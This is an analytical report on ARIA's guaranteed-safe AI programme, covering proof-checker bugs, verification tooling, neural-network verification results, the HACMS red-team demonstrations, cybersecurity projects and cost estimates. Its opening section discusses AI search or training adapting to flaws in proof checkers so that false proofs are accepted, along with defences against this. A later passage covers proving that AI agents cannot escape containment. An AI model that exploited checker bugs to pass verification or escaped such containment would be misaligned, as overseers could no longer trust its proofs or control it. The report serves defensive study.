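The Lean developers recommend a tool called comparator for proofs that may be dishonest. It checks an exported proof separately from the code that produced it, allows only a conservative set of axioms, and rejects native_decide. Comparator would have stopped the first bug in the table, but the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) says the second could be exploited even through comparator.

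An independently written second checker gives more protection. If each of two checkers accepted a wrong proof one time in a million, and their failures were independent, both would accept it one time in a trillion. But the Collatz "disproof" also passed nanoda, which didn't have the kernel's bug. Kumar's proof also exploited an unrelated bug in nanoda, which its developers fixed at about the same time. Someone who can study both checkers can look for a wrong proof that both accept, so we can't assume their failures are independent and multiply the probabilities.

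Developers can also prove a checker correct. Candle, a 2022 checker for a simpler logic than Lean's, comes with a proof that covers its machine code. The proof rules out most ordinary programming errors, though users still have to trust the processor and the checker used for that proof.

Withholding feedback is a defence that takes fewer resources. Agents could use one fast checker while they search, and developers could run several others once, on separate machines, before accepting the finished proof. With no feedback from the final checkers, neither the search nor later training could adapt to their flaws. This works only if developers investigate any rejection at the final stage, because sending the agents back to try again would restore the feedback.

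### The infrastructure ARIA wants

Ammann wants ARIA's backend to hold models, specifications and proofs as structured objects instead of text files. An agent could then query the database for every theorem that depends on the store's minimum charge, which in a text file would be just a character on a line.

Many agents will work at once, so each needs its own copy of the codebase, and the copies have to merge later. Suppose the store holds six units and must keep five. One agent writes a controller that may discharge a unit if five will remain, and another writes a maintenance routine with the same rule. Each agent proves its own program safe. The two programs are in different files, so ordinary version control merges them without reporting a conflict, but if both discharge a unit in the same hour, the store drops to four. Ammann wants a merge to report the constraint that the combination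 violates. The proofs about the separate programs would remain valid but would not apply to the merged system.

She also wants the database to accept a change only with a proof that it preserves the stated constraints. Any theorem in the database would then be true, provided the checker and its axioms are sound. If they aren't, a single false theorem could let agents prove whatever they were asked to prove using only valid steps, because anything follows from a contradiction. The database should therefore record which checker accepted each theorem and what the theorem depends on, so that operators can recheck the affected part after a bug fix. Ammann's plan to preserve the history of every successful and failed attempt would help.

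Checking also has to be incremental, so that adding a fact doesn't require rechecking everything. This matters less at today's scale, since one checker rechecked all of Mathlib in 63 seconds. A library 1,000 times larger would take 17.5 hours at the same speed, which is far too slow if thousands of agents keep changing it.

Much of the delay occurs before the kernel runs, when Lean turns commands into a detailed proof. The September release fixed a fault in this stage that had made one test case use more than 41 gigabytes of memory. That case now finishes in about 1.2 seconds. Speeding up this stage is safer than speeding up the kernel, because the kernel should reject any faulty proof that results. Ammann also wants checks to run in parallel, perhaps on the same hardware as the language model. That would shorten the wait between attempts, but the checker should still run in a separate process,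 since some of the bugs in 2026 worked only from inside Lean's own process.

Parts of this infrastructure already exist. Lean's build tool can reuse earlier results, programmers have long had version control, and some databases let users edit local copies and merge them later. Ammann bets that developers can now combine such parts around AI agents. In his 2025 call, Dalrymple asked teams to start by working out detailed requirements with the theorists. He also wanted the backend to return a counterexample or a useful error message when a proof fails.

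### Certificates from automated solvers

Dafny and Verus leave routine proof steps to an automatic solver, which is a far larger program than a proof checker's kernel. Some solvers can write a certificate for each answer, so users don't have to trust the solver.

Let c be the store's charge and p the discharge already ordered. The invariant says that c − p ≥ 5, and p is never negative. To show that the charge can't fall to four, the solver must show that no values satisfy all of

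c − p ≥ 5, p ≥ 0 and 4 − c ≥ 0.

Adding the three inequalities gives 4 ≥ 5, so they cannot all be true. The certificate is the instruction to add each inequality once. In larger problems, it lists what multiple of each inequality to add.

Alethe is a format for proof certificates in which each step names the rule it uses, and arithmetic steps can include the multiples used to combine inequalities. LFSC, another format, puts the rules in a file that the checker reads. One small checker can then handle several kinds of reasoning, but an auditor has to trust the rule file as well as the checker.

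Dalrymple asked for a backend that could check Alethe, Lean proofs, neural barrier certificates and several other formats. Each new format adds code that might accept a false claim. Developers can avoid this by turning an outside certificate into a Lean proof, which *The Equational Theories Project* describes as existing practice. Lean's kernel then does every final check, though this is usually slower.

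### Verifying neural networks

A neural network is an ordinary mathematical function, so a tool can try to prove that its output stays within limits for every input in some range. Take a tiny network that decides how much the store discharges:

y = r(x) − r(2x − 1), where r(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise.

The input x, a measure of expected demand, lies between −1 and 1, and y must never exceed 0.6. The simplest method tracks each part's range separately. Both r(x) and r(2x − 1) lie between 0 and 1, so this method proves only that y is at most 1, which is too weak to show that y stays within 0.6.

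The leading tools replace each bend in the function with straight lines, a method called linear bound propagation. Here r(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, and r(2x − 1) is at least a(2x − 1) for any a from 0 to 1. The tool searches for the a that gives the tightest upper limit on y. With a = 1/4, the x terms cancel and the limit is 0.75, which is still too high.

The tool then branches by splitting the problem at x = 0. If x is negative, r(x) is 0 and y can't be positive. If x is positive, r(x) is exactly x, and choosing a = 1/2 gives y ≤ x − (x − 1/2) = 0.5. Both cases meet the limit, so the proof is complete. A certificate would consist of the split and the value 1/2, and a checker could confirm it in moments. But the number of cases can double with every split. If the tool had to split at 1,000 bends, there could be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ cases, a number with 302 digits.

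Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, compared 13 tools on tasks of this kind. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which uses linear bounds with branching, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track (94 per cent), with proofs for 1,982 and counterexamples for the other 1,182.

The high success rate applies mostly to small networks. Almost a third of the tasks came from a single benchmark whose networks have about 4,000 parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The largest network, the image classifier VGGNet16, has 138 million, but only 18 tasks used it, and some of those changed just one pixel. It was also the largest in the previous year's competition, described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Size isn't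 the only obstacle. On networks that one proposer had trained to be easier to verify, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 5 per cent of 60,000 tasks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each.

Frontier models are far larger than this. DeepSeek-V3, an open language model from 2024, has 671 billion parameters, nearly 5,000 times as many as VGGNet16. Language models are also transformers, whose outputs are harder to bound, and the competition's benchmark for vision transformers used networks with at most 76,000 parameters and three layers. A much faster tool would still need a formal property to prove, and the competition's image tasks mainly test whether small changes to a picture alter its label.

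The small networks matter more for GS AI. One benchmark tests whether neural safety certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables hold throughout a bounded region. Another tests whether networks that predict settings for a power grid would break its physical limits by too much. These networks have at most 680,000 parameters, well within the range the tools handle, although their size doesn't make them easy to verify.

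The competition doesn't yet show that such answers are safe to rely on. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such answer, NeuralSAT had 94, and an unfinished tool had 955, partly because of a last-minute bug. When a tool wrongly reports that a property holds, the organisers generally find out only if another tool produces a counterexample, so they would miss a mistake that all the tools shared.

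The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 tasks with no recorded errors. Two researchers built it in two months using Claude Code. A verifier written by AI is one more untrusted program, which makes certificates more important. Ladner and colleagues name proofs for "holds" answers as a longer-term goal of the competition. Until tools supply these proofs, anyone who uses such a tool to check a neural supermartingale certificate has to trust a large program running on graphics processors instead of a small proof-checking kernel.

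### Models that prove their own answers

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, train a model to prove to a simple verifier that its answer is right, over several rounds of questions if necessary. The network itself doesn't need to be verified. For example, a model might answer that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6, and supply the numbers −1 and 3 as proof. The verifier checks that 6 divides 84 and 30, and that 84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6. Any number that divides 84 and 30 must also divide this sum, so no common divisor is larger than 6.

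The verifier is guaranteed to almost never accept a wrong answer, whatever the input and however the model was trained. The model should usually produce a right answer with an acceptable proof on inputs like those it was trained for, but this part of the guarantee holds only on average. The model may fail on a particular input, in which case the user gets no verified answer.

This works for a network of any size because the verifier doesn't examine the network's internals. But it covers only one answer at a time, and somebody must first define what counts as a correct answer and find an efficient way to check it. A model that proposes a supermartingale certificate for the store could meet these conditions. A model that advises the operator whether to buy a second store could do so only if somebody first wrote a specification and a world model for that decision.

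## Which promised demonstrations have been delivered?

Proponents of GS AI have said what they would demonstrate with their tools, and sometimes by when. The table compares those goals with what had been delivered by December 2026. It also includes HACMS, the DARPA programme mentioned earlier. Its goal predates GS AI, but ARIA's current plan builds on the result.

A goal counts as met only if someone built what it called for and tested it as required. A goal with only a grant, a call for proposals or unfinished software counts as pending. "Dropped" means the people responsible stopped pursuing the goal, not that they tried and failed.

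| Goal | Who set it, and when | What would count as success | What happened by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles that resist remote attack | DARPA, 2012 | The rebuilt vehicles still work, and expert attackers can't break in | Attackers failed against a quadcopter and then a helicopter | Met |
| Toy version of the method in a video-game world | Kolly and Segerie's annex, 2023 | A small working example | A review two years later complained that there were no toy demonstrations | Dropped |
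| Joint commitment by AI companies, then an international consortium | Kolly and Segerie's annex, 2023 | Commitment by 2028, consortium by 2029 | Not yet due, but Ammann thinks timely agreement has become less likely | Pending |
| Modelling tool for non-mathematicians | Dalrymple, 2024 | Experts in other fields write models and safety specifications that fit together | CatColab joins models but doesn't carry proofs about them | Partly met |
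| Learned controller with proven bounds | Dalrymple, 2024 | In simulation, it beats uncertified controllers on an important complex system | ARIA cancelled the team that was to build it | Dropped |
| Production deployment | Dalrymple, 2024 | An organisation keeps a guaranteed AI system in use | ARIA cancelled the second phase for physical systems and now seeks users for verified software | Dropped for physical systems, pending for software |
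| Single definition of the modelling languages | ARIA, for its theory projects | One document of about the length of a dissertation | Separate papers; the definition was still an aim in May 2026 | Pending |
| Verified firewall | Dalrymple, in an interview with ARIA, 2025 | A proven firewall for links between parts of critical infrastructure; no date | ARIA's 2026 call includes network perimeters among its targets | Pending |
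| Open-source toolkit | Ammann, 2026 | It makes the programme's demonstrations possible by the end of 2027 | ARIA is building and testing it | Pending |
| Security software with machine-checked proofs | ARIA, 2026 | Production-grade components withstand a red team by November 2027 | ARIA has funded eight projects | Pending |

### The three goals of 2024

In 2024 Dalrymple thought that the programme would be valuable if any one of its three demonstrations succeeded, and that success in all three would reveal a scalable path to safe transformative AI.

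Of the three, only the modelling tool has been partly built. The closest existing tool is CatColab, the Topos Institute's web application for building and joining models, which Ammann lists among the works that inform the programme.

With such a tool, the operator of the energy store could draw a model of the battery, the weather and the customers. But the goal also requires the operator to state the limit of 1 in 10,000. CatColab's developers also built the earlier examples themselves, without safety proofs. A better test would be whether a grid engineer can build a useful model without a mathematician's help.

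Dalrymple's goal also included a proof language and checker for AI systems. Lean already does this job for mathematics and software, so AI systems can use it before ARIA's version is ready. But Lean has no standard way to describe batteries, weather or customers, so ARIA still has to supply one.

Work on the learned controller progressed least. ARIA paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. It set a deadline of 1 October 2025 for the £18m award, then cancelled the award, so this part of the programme produced plans but no controller.

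The closest published results come from outside this competition. Žikelić and colleagues certified controllers for simulated systems with two state variables, which are far simpler than the "complex system of significance" that Dalrymple wanted. ARIA stopped before anyone tried to build a controller for such a system, so the cancellation is not evidence that one can't be built. Dalrymple's claim is about as untested as it was in 2024.

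The deployment goal required an organisation to maintain the system in production, so a pilot would not have met it. Dalrymple also wanted a proof of concept by the end of the programme in at least one narrow field where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. The proof of concept had to perform better than existing operations and be more robust.

Ammann defines success within the programme's lifetime more loosely, as "credible proof points" on consequential systems and a toolkit that makes them possible. She wants real users to be able to compare the results with existing baselines but doesn't require the verified system to do better. This makes success easier to reach, and outsiders will find it harder to judge in 2028 whether the programme succeeded.

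### One language from 22 projects

ARIA funds 22 theory projects and gave them the joint task of writing one definition of the languages in which people and AI systems will describe world models, probabilistic specifications, neural controllers and proof certificates. The definition must specify which expressions are allowed, how software should store them, and what each one means mathematically.

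Having only one definition matters because different teams may model parts of the same system in different ways. One team might describe the weather around the energy store as a Petri net, while another describes its customers with a probabilistic program. Unless both descriptions have a meaning in a common language, nobody can state what it would take for the store to be safe with that weather and those customers, let alone prove it.

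The projects come from very different traditions. They cover Petri nets, string diagrams (drawings of processes as boxes connected by wires), probabilistic programs, supermartingale certificates and fast calculation with large neural networks. This breadth makes the language less likely to leave out something important, but it also makes it harder to agree on a single definition.

In May 2026 Ammann still described the definition as something the programme aims to deliver, along with a library of results about combining models. She compares the most ambitious version to Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970, the theory behind SQL databases. So far the theorists have delivered research papers. Capucci and Myers, who lead separate projects, co-wrote their paper on joining stable systems. Their collaboration is a modest sign of progress towards a common language, because Dalrymple planned to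 judge the theorists largely by how much they built on one another's work. But the paper covers only one method of proof and is far from a definition that programmers could implement.

The software is due late in the programme. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a notice for applicants, allowed 27 months for the backend and 30 months for the human interface, with a decision after 12 months on whether to continue. A 27-month project that ends with the programme in December 2027 would have started in October 2025 and reached that decision in October 2026. ARIA left the tooling teams' contracts and objectives unchanged when Ammann took over. In late 2026, ARIA still said it was building and testing the toolkit, which is consistent with this timetable.

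The cybersecurity teams began work before ARIA's toolkit was finished, and in SoTA Letters ARIA invites them to "take whatever AI and tooling you can get your hands on". Ammann's definition of success requires showing both that AI can make formal verification practical and that ARIA's toolkit helped. A team that succeeds with Lean and a commercial language model will have shown only the first.

### The nine application projects

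Nine teams began work on applications in 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*. It would be unfair to judge them by the deployment goal, because Dalrymple had planned this first phase as preparation. Small, part-time projects would study customers' needs and draft models and specifications by hand while others built the tools.

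The pharmaceutical supply-chain project, SAILS, has delivered a good deal by that standard. Dei Vilkinsons and Ciaran Morinan, the chief executive and chief technology officer of HASH, lead the project. ARIA reports that they interviewed more than 80 people who work in biopharmaceutical supply chains. The team has also modelled these supply chains mathematically, assembled a library, and worked out where Safeguarded AI would be most useful.

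A warehouse that must not run out of a drug resembles the energy store, with deliveries as gains and prescriptions as losses. A guarantee would limit the probability of a shortage over a period such as a year. ARIA's account of SAILS doesn't include such a limit or a controller that meets one. The team is working with industrial partners to "build, test, and scale" AI tools, and this work could still lead to the kind of deployment Dalrymple wanted. ARIA has cancelled the phase that would have paid for that deployment, but has said it might extend a few projects that had made exceptional progress.

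The University of Oxford describes the aims of two of the other projects. SAGEflex concerns the electricity grid in Great Britain, where millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and home batteries could shift their demand to times when power is plentiful. Managing so many devices centrally would be difficult, so the team is exploring multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which each device learns to make its own decisions while cooperating with the others. Power companies haven't adopted this method because it lacks safety guarantees.

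The SAGEflex team planned to write safety specifications, a series of test problems, and software for designing and comparing controllers. The project fits Dalrymple's criteria for early applications well and is the one closest to the energy store. A proven limit for even a few hundred home batteries would be a much better test of GS AI than a firewall.

The second Oxford project, led by Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker, is about AI systems that automate business processes. The team planned to describe each process as a probabilistic model and analyse it with the probabilistic model checker PRISM. PRISM was already mature, so the new part would be a workflow that lets companies use it on processes of realistic size. In 2025 the university announced what both projects intended to do, which is not enough to count either as a delivered demonstration.

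### What HACMS demonstrated

HACMS, which ran from 2012 to 2017, is the best evidence that formal proofs can protect a real machine from attackers. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes an initial attack by a red team, professionals who try to break into a system so that its builders can learn from the result. The team had six weeks with the vehicles and their source code, and found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. In one case, they connected to a small quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls.

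The researchers then worked in three phases of 18 months. In the first, they rebuilt the quadcopter's software, producing about 80,000 lines of what they called high-assurance code. They wrote much of it in a new language that rules out common memory errors, such as writing past the end of a list. They proved three properties of the whole system:

- The software is memory safe.
- It drops every message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials.
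- If a valid message reaches the quadcopter, the motor controller eventually acts on it.

One of the tools they used for such system-wide proofs relied on assume-guarantee reasoning, the method that earlier joined the store to the hospital. The red team returned for another six weeks, again with all the source code, and couldn't break in by radio.

None of the three properties concerns flying, so a quadcopter could satisfy all of them and still crash in a gust of wind. The new version also had only about 80 per cent of the original's navigation between GPS points.

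The second phase was more realistic, because engineers can rarely replace all the software in a vehicle. The researchers added an unverified program that processed camera images under Linux. They ran it on the same computer as the verified software that handled communications and flight plans, with the seL4 microkernel keeping the two apart. They gave the red team full administrator rights on the Linux side. In six weeks, the attackers could neither escape the Linux partition nor disrupt the vehicle's operation. In one test, they disabled the camera program while the quadcopter was in the air, but the flight-critical functions kept working.

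Boeing's engineers organised the software of an unmanned helicopter, large enough to carry two pilots, in a similar way. The helicopter flew 18 months ahead of schedule, and the safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled. This counts against the common assumption that verified software must be too slow for practical use.

The third phase added geofencing, a verified monitor that overrides the other software if the vehicle is about to leave a set area. In the final demonstration, neither malware loaded by a disloyal maintenance worker nor malware hidden in a new camera could make the helicopter leave its area. Like the trusted backup in Dalrymple's 2024 design, the monitor makes the system safe without anyone having to understand the software it overrides.

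For the HACMS proofs, Fisher and colleagues assumed that the hardware was correct and that attackers had no physical access, though the demonstration with the maintenance worker relaxed the second assumption somewhat. The proofs also didn't cover jamming, because the third property applies only to messages that arrive.

Tests of CompCert, a verified compiler that helped persuade DARPA to fund HACMS, show how much such assumptions matter. In 2011 the computer scientist John Regehr reported 325 bugs that his random tests had found in various C compilers, including CompCert. CompCert's bugs were in a part that nobody had verified and in its model of the hardware. Every other compiler had a kind of error that the tests did not find in CompCert's verified part, despite about six years of processor time.

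Two cautions apply to HACMS as evidence for GS AI. Kathleen Fisher led the programme and is now ARIA's chief executive, so the published account comes partly from someone with a stake in it, although anyone can inspect the quadcopter's code. More importantly, the properties the researchers proved contained no probabilities, and proving them required no model of wind, customers or human behaviour. HACMS showed that proofs can keep attackers out of a system. For the energy store, the same methods could stop an intruder from switching off the battery but couldn't establish that the charge will last through a calm week.

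### The eight cybersecurity projects

ARIA wants to find out whether AI can make this kind of protection practical on a much larger scale. In late 2026 it put £22m into eight projects, more than the three to six building teams and one red team it had planned for. The targets it describes range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices.

In its May 2026 call, ARIA laid out how it would test the results. Each building team, or blue team, works in eight-week cycles. The team spends six weeks building a component and proving that it meets a declared specification under stated assumptions about the attacker. An independent red team then attacks the component for a week and reports every attempt, with enough detail to reproduce any that worked. In the last week, the blue team studies the report and proposes its next target, which ARIA has to approve.

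Eight such cycles fit between the planned start on 1 September 2026 and the end of November 2027. A team that started on time would have finished its first cycle in late October and would face the red team a second time in mid-December. Teams can also join in a further round, for which Innovate UK Business Connect gave a deadline of 31 October 2026. A team chosen in that round would have had little time to build anything by December. So it is too early to expect much from these projects.

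ARIA's attackers get one week, compared with six in HACMS, so a failed attack would be weaker evidence that a system is secure. But ARIA's attackers can watch the blue teams work from the start, so they will be familiar with the code when the week begins. ARIA also expects them to use AI heavily, and AI can try far more attacks in a week than people could in 2015. These two differences may make up for the shorter time.

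The changing targets are a bigger problem for judging the results. Each cycle has a clear goal, because the team declares its specification before the attack. But a team that always chose easy targets would succeed repeatedly without showing that AI had made verification practical at scale. ARIA's approval of each target is meant to prevent this. Outsiders could check whether the targets were too easy if they had each specification as it stood before the attack and the red team's report, including the attacks that succeeded.

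An ARIA team could go beyond HACMS by proving something important about Android code that is already on people's phones. Fisher and colleagues, who worked on HACMS, advise against verifying existing programs because verifiers have to work out from old code what it should do, and can't redesign it to make the proof easier.

Even complete success would leave many attacks possible. ARIA's call excludes attacks that rely on social engineering (tricking people into giving access), badly configured systems, physical side channels or compromised suppliers. ARIA estimates that attacks on code alone account for 30 to 40 per cent of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks.

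The project on containing AI agents comes closest to the original purpose of GS AI. The second phase of HACMS is a direct precedent, because an AI agent confined to one partition is in much the same position as the attackers who had full control of the Linux partition. A containment proof could establish that the agent can't get out, however capable it is. But an agent that runs the energy store needs permission to discharge the battery, and that permission alone could let it empty the store. To rule that out, somebody still has to write a specification and a world model for the store.

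## What would the work cost in money, people and time?

The table separates budgets, forecasts and aspirations. A budget is the sum a funder has agreed to spend, such as the £22m that ARIA has put into its eight cybersecurity projects, but the work may turn out to need much more. A forecast is somebody's judgment of what the work will take. An aspiration is a figure that proponents hope to reach, or think they must reach for their plan to succeed. The earliest budget figure in the table comes from *Davidad's Provably Safe AI Architecture*, a forum post of February 2024, and the figure for machine learning comes from DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025), a notice for applicants.

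| Figure | Kind | Source and date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than the Large Hadron Collider | Forecast | Dalrymple, as Kolly and Segerie report, 2023 | World model for the Open Agency Architecture |
| A year or more | Forecast | Kolly and Segerie, 2023 | Pause in building larger AI models while companies carry out that plan |
| £10m to £50m over three years | Early budget range | *Davidad's Provably Safe AI Architecture*, 2024 | ARIA's programme |
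| Under 15 years, with over 5% of unconstrained AI's value along the way | Aspiration | Dalrymple, 2024 | The whole safe route, until the acute danger from AI ends |
| £18m | Budget, later moved to tooling | DevelopmentAid, 2025 | One machine-learning team |
| End of 2027 | Planned end | Ammann, 2026 | ARIA's programme |
| £59m | Budget | Innovate UK Business Connect, 2026 | ARIA's programme |
| £2.5m to £3.5m | Budget | Innovate UK Business Connect, 2026 | Each cybersecurity team |

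The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, cost several billion pounds. Dalrymple's forecast therefore allows for a world model costing dozens of times ARIA's whole budget. One online commenter thought the simulation would take closer to 60 years than 6. Kolly and Segerie thought the expense might make the plan fail, because developers could afford it only when they were already close to human-level AI, and all the major companies would have to agree to wait.

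### How ARIA divides its money

The £59m is £9m more than the top of the 2024 range. It averages about £17m a year over the three and a half years from mid-2024 to the end of 2027.

Ammann says that moving the £18m from machine learning to tooling made the tooling work faster and more ambitious. She wrote in SoTA Letters that the cybersecurity call offered £20m. ARIA eventually committed £22m, an average of £2.75m for each of the eight projects. If the £18m and the £22m both come out of the £59m, about £19m remains for everything else, including the 22 theory projects, the original tooling budget, the nine early application projects and the social science.

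If one specialist costs £150,000 a year, including overheads, ARIA's whole budget would pay for about 390 person-years of work, and a cybersecurity team's grant would pay for 17 to 23. These figures leave no money for computing time.

### The game behind the 15-year condition

Dalrymple did not predict that the safe route would take 15 years. He asked how short and how profitable it would have to be before rival AI powers could rationally agree to follow it. His answer comes from the game mentioned earlier, in which two players each choose between mainstream AI and AI with guarantees. Dalrymple assumes the following:

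- Winning the race with mainstream AI, without an accident, is worth 1. Losing to a rival who does so is worth 0.1, and an accident is worth 0 to both.
- Mainstream AI ends in an accident half the time, and guaranteed AI 0.6 per cent of the time.
- If both players make the same choice, each wins half the time. A player who chooses guarantees while the other races wins only 5 per cent of the time.
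- If the winner's AI has guarantees, the loser still gets at least 99 per cent of what the winner gets.

Guaranteed AI is worth less than mainstream AI because developers have to hold back for T years. During those years they earn only a share α₀ of what mainstream AI would earn, and afterwards they earn all of it. The fraction of mainstream AI's value that they keep is

α = α₀(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ.

Here γ is 1/1.0533, because Dalrymple discounts the future by 5.33 per cent a year, the American interest rate when he wrote. The first term is the income from the restricted years and the second is everything after them. For a route that takes 10 years and earns 16.9 per cent along the way, γ¹⁰ is about 0.595, so α is 0.169 × 0.405 + 0.595, or about 0.66. Each player can then expect:

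| | The other chooses guarantees | The other chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| You choose guarantees | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| You choose mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

If one player chooses guarantees, the other does best to choose them too, because the payoff is 0.66 rather than 0.51. If one player races, the other does best to race too. These payoffs make the game a stag hunt.

By the same formula, cooperation is the better reply to cooperation when α is above about 0.505. When both players choose guarantees, each can expect 0.989α. If one defects instead, that player can expect 0.475 + 0.049α, where 0.475 is the 95 per cent chance of winning times the 50 per cent chance of avoiding an accident.

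A route that takes exactly 15 years and earns exactly 5 per cent falls just short, with an α of 0.486. α rises to 0.509, which is enough, if the route takes 14 years and earns 5 per cent, or takes 13 years and earns no interim income. The 5 per cent therefore makes up for only about one extra year, and α depends mostly on how long the route takes.

The result also depends heavily on the assumed risk of an accident. Dalrymple used 50 per cent because he regarded it as the least confident assumption, not as an estimate of the danger. With the 13 years and 6 per cent that he hoped people would come to expect, cooperation is rational only if the players put the risk from mainstream AI above about 47 per cent. Players who put it at 10 per cent would cooperate only if the safe route took less than two years.

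Cooperation is easier for patient players. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, which Dalrymple uses in a separate check, the 47 per cent falls to about 12 per cent. The 15-year condition is therefore reasonable for players who are very worried or very patient, but much too generous for a government that is neither.

### What seL4 cost

One way to estimate the cost is to extrapolate from the seL4 microkernel, whose developers recorded the size of the work and the time it took. Ammann's letter in SoTA Letters gives about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or 344 lines per person-year. If effort grew in proportion to size, a million lines would take about 2,900 person-years. At £150,000 per person-year, that would cost £435m, more than seven times ARIA's budget.

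The developers' own figures are slightly different. *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the group that built seL4, gives a total of about 25 person-years for design, documentation, programming and proof. Of the 9,300 lines of code, 8,700 are C and 600 are assembly. The 2009 proof covered only 7,500 lines, leaving out the assembly code and the 1,200 lines of C that start the system up. The team therefore verified 300 lines per person-year, and at that rate a million lines would take about 3,300 person-years.

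The team's 2009 breakdown lists 2.2 person-years for the kernel and 20 for the proof, a total of 22.2. Of the 20, about 9 went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse, and 11 into the proof of seL4 itself. The three totals of 22, 25 and 27 person-years differ by about a fifth, which hardly matters in such a rough extrapolation.

It matters much more whether a new project has to repeat the research. The team expected a similar kernel to take 8 person-years the second time, 6 of them for the proof. At that rate, a million lines would take about 1,070 person-years. The 8-year figure is a forecast, but the team had just done the work and knew which parts had been wasted.

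Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2017) conclude in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* that verifying seL4 was already cheaper than full high-assurance certification, the process of documents and tests that customers demand for the most critical software. They estimate that it was about five times as expensive as good ordinary engineering of embedded systems.

The comparison with certification is less certain, because the team has published two versions of the industry's rule of thumb for its cost. Trustworthy Systems gives $1,000 a line of code, or $8.7m for seL4, while the 2009 breakdown gives $10,000 a line, or $87m. At the lower rate, 25 person-years of work is cheaper than certification only if each person-year costs less than $348,000. It probably does, but the saving is far smaller than at the higher rate.

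### The cost of keeping a proof up to date

When software changes, its proof has to change too. The seL4 developers wrote a simple new system call (a request that programs can make to the kernel) in a day and adjusted the proof in less than a week. Another change, which gave programs single-use permissions to reply to a message, affected less than 5 per cent of the code. Verifying it took about a person-year, or 17 per cent of the original proof effort, because the new permissions broke assumptions that the developers had relied on throughout the kernel.

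The proofs also grew as the developers set out to prove more, so a budget for only the first proof would be too small. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* describes later proofs about the compiled program and about what each program may access. The proofs grew from 200,000 lines in 2009 to about 500,000 in 2015 and more than 600,000 by 2017, although the last figure includes software that runs on top of the kernel.

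### Does cost grow in proportion to size?

The figure of 2,900 person-years rests on the assumption that a program twice as large takes twice the effort. Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015) give a reason to doubt this in *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification*. They found that the length of a proof grows with the square of the size of the statement it proves, so a statement twice as large typically has a proof four times as long. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Measurement and Estimation*, the relationship was consistent across 15,018 lemmas. The lemmas came from seL4 and two other large verification projects, and their proofs total about 215,000 lines, according to Matichuk and colleagues.

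A million lines of code is about 108 times as much as seL4, whose proof took 20 person-years. If the statement to prove were also 108 times as large, proof length grew with the square of the statement's size, and effort grew in proportion to proof length, the proof would take about 230,000 person-years.

In practice, though, engineers would divide a large statement into smaller ones, because the quadratic relationship between statement size and proof length applies to each lemma separately. Suppose a statement of size 100 needs 100², or 10,000, lines of proof. Ten separate statements of size 10 need 100 lines each, or 1,000 altogether. Each part also has to include assumptions about its neighbours. If these double the size of each statement, the ten proofs need 400 lines each, or 4,000 altogether, which is still less than half the original 10,000.

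The figure of 2,900 person-years applies to a system that divides cleanly into about 108 parts the size of seL4. A system whose parts depend heavily on one another could take many more person-years, and such systems are common among programs that weren't designed for proof. The study gives no estimate for them, but it suggests that good assume-guarantee reasoning could save more money than a moderately faster proof search.

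It also undermines a popular measure of progress, the *proof-to-code ratio*, which is the length of a proof divided by the length of the program. The blog post *benchmarking crimes meet formal verification* (2025) argues that comparing these ratios makes sense only if proof length grows in proportion to program length. seL4 has about 27 lines of proof for each verified line of code, while Tan's typical range, quoted earlier, is three to ten. But if proofs grow with the square of program size, a program one-tenth as large as seL4 would have a ratio of about 2.7 with the same methods, so a low ratio may just reflect a small program.

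### How far AI could reduce the total

If ordinary engineering costs one unit and verified engineering costs five, as Klein and colleagues estimated, then proof and related work make up 80 per cent of the total. Let p be that share, and suppose AI makes it s times cheaper. The fraction of the original cost that remains is

(1 − p) + p/s.

If proof is 80 per cent of the work (p = 0.8) and comes to need a tenth of the effort (s = 10), the total falls to 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of what it was. Even if proof took no work at all, the total would fall only fivefold, and the million-line project would still need 580 person-years, or £87m at the assumed rate. In the 2009 breakdown, proof was 90 per cent of the work on seL4, which would raise the maximum reduction to tenfold.

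Larger projects could gain more from having AI do the proof. Suppose a project needs 80 units of proof work and 20 of other work, and it then becomes ten times as large without being divided up. The other work grows to 200 units, but the proof work grows to 8,000 if it rises with the square of size. If AI eliminated the proof work, the total would fall from 8,200 units to 200, a 41-fold reduction. AI would therefore help most with large systems that are hard to divide up and that people can't afford to verify by hand.

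The saving on maintenance could also be large. Developers avoid changing verified software when a small change may require a person-year of proof work. If AI could repair the proof overnight, they could keep improving the program.

AI can also cut the remaining 20 per cent, since it writes code. If it halved that part and made proof free, the total would fall tenfold. But that part also includes deciding what the software should do, and people have to check whatever an AI system proposes there.

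### The price of an AI-written proof

The estimates above wrongly treat proof as free or nearly free. In SoTA Letters, Ammann reports how often AI models succeed on a benchmark and what they achieved with the zlib library, but not what any of it cost. The success rate alone isn't enough to work out the cost of each success, because the user also pays for failed attempts.

The seL4 proof took 20 person-years for 200,000 lines, which comes to £15 a line at £150,000 per person-year. The team expected that it could repeat the proof in 6 person-years, which would reduce the cost to £4.50 a line. To save money, an AI system has to produce accepted lines for less than that, including the cost of failed attempts and human supervision.

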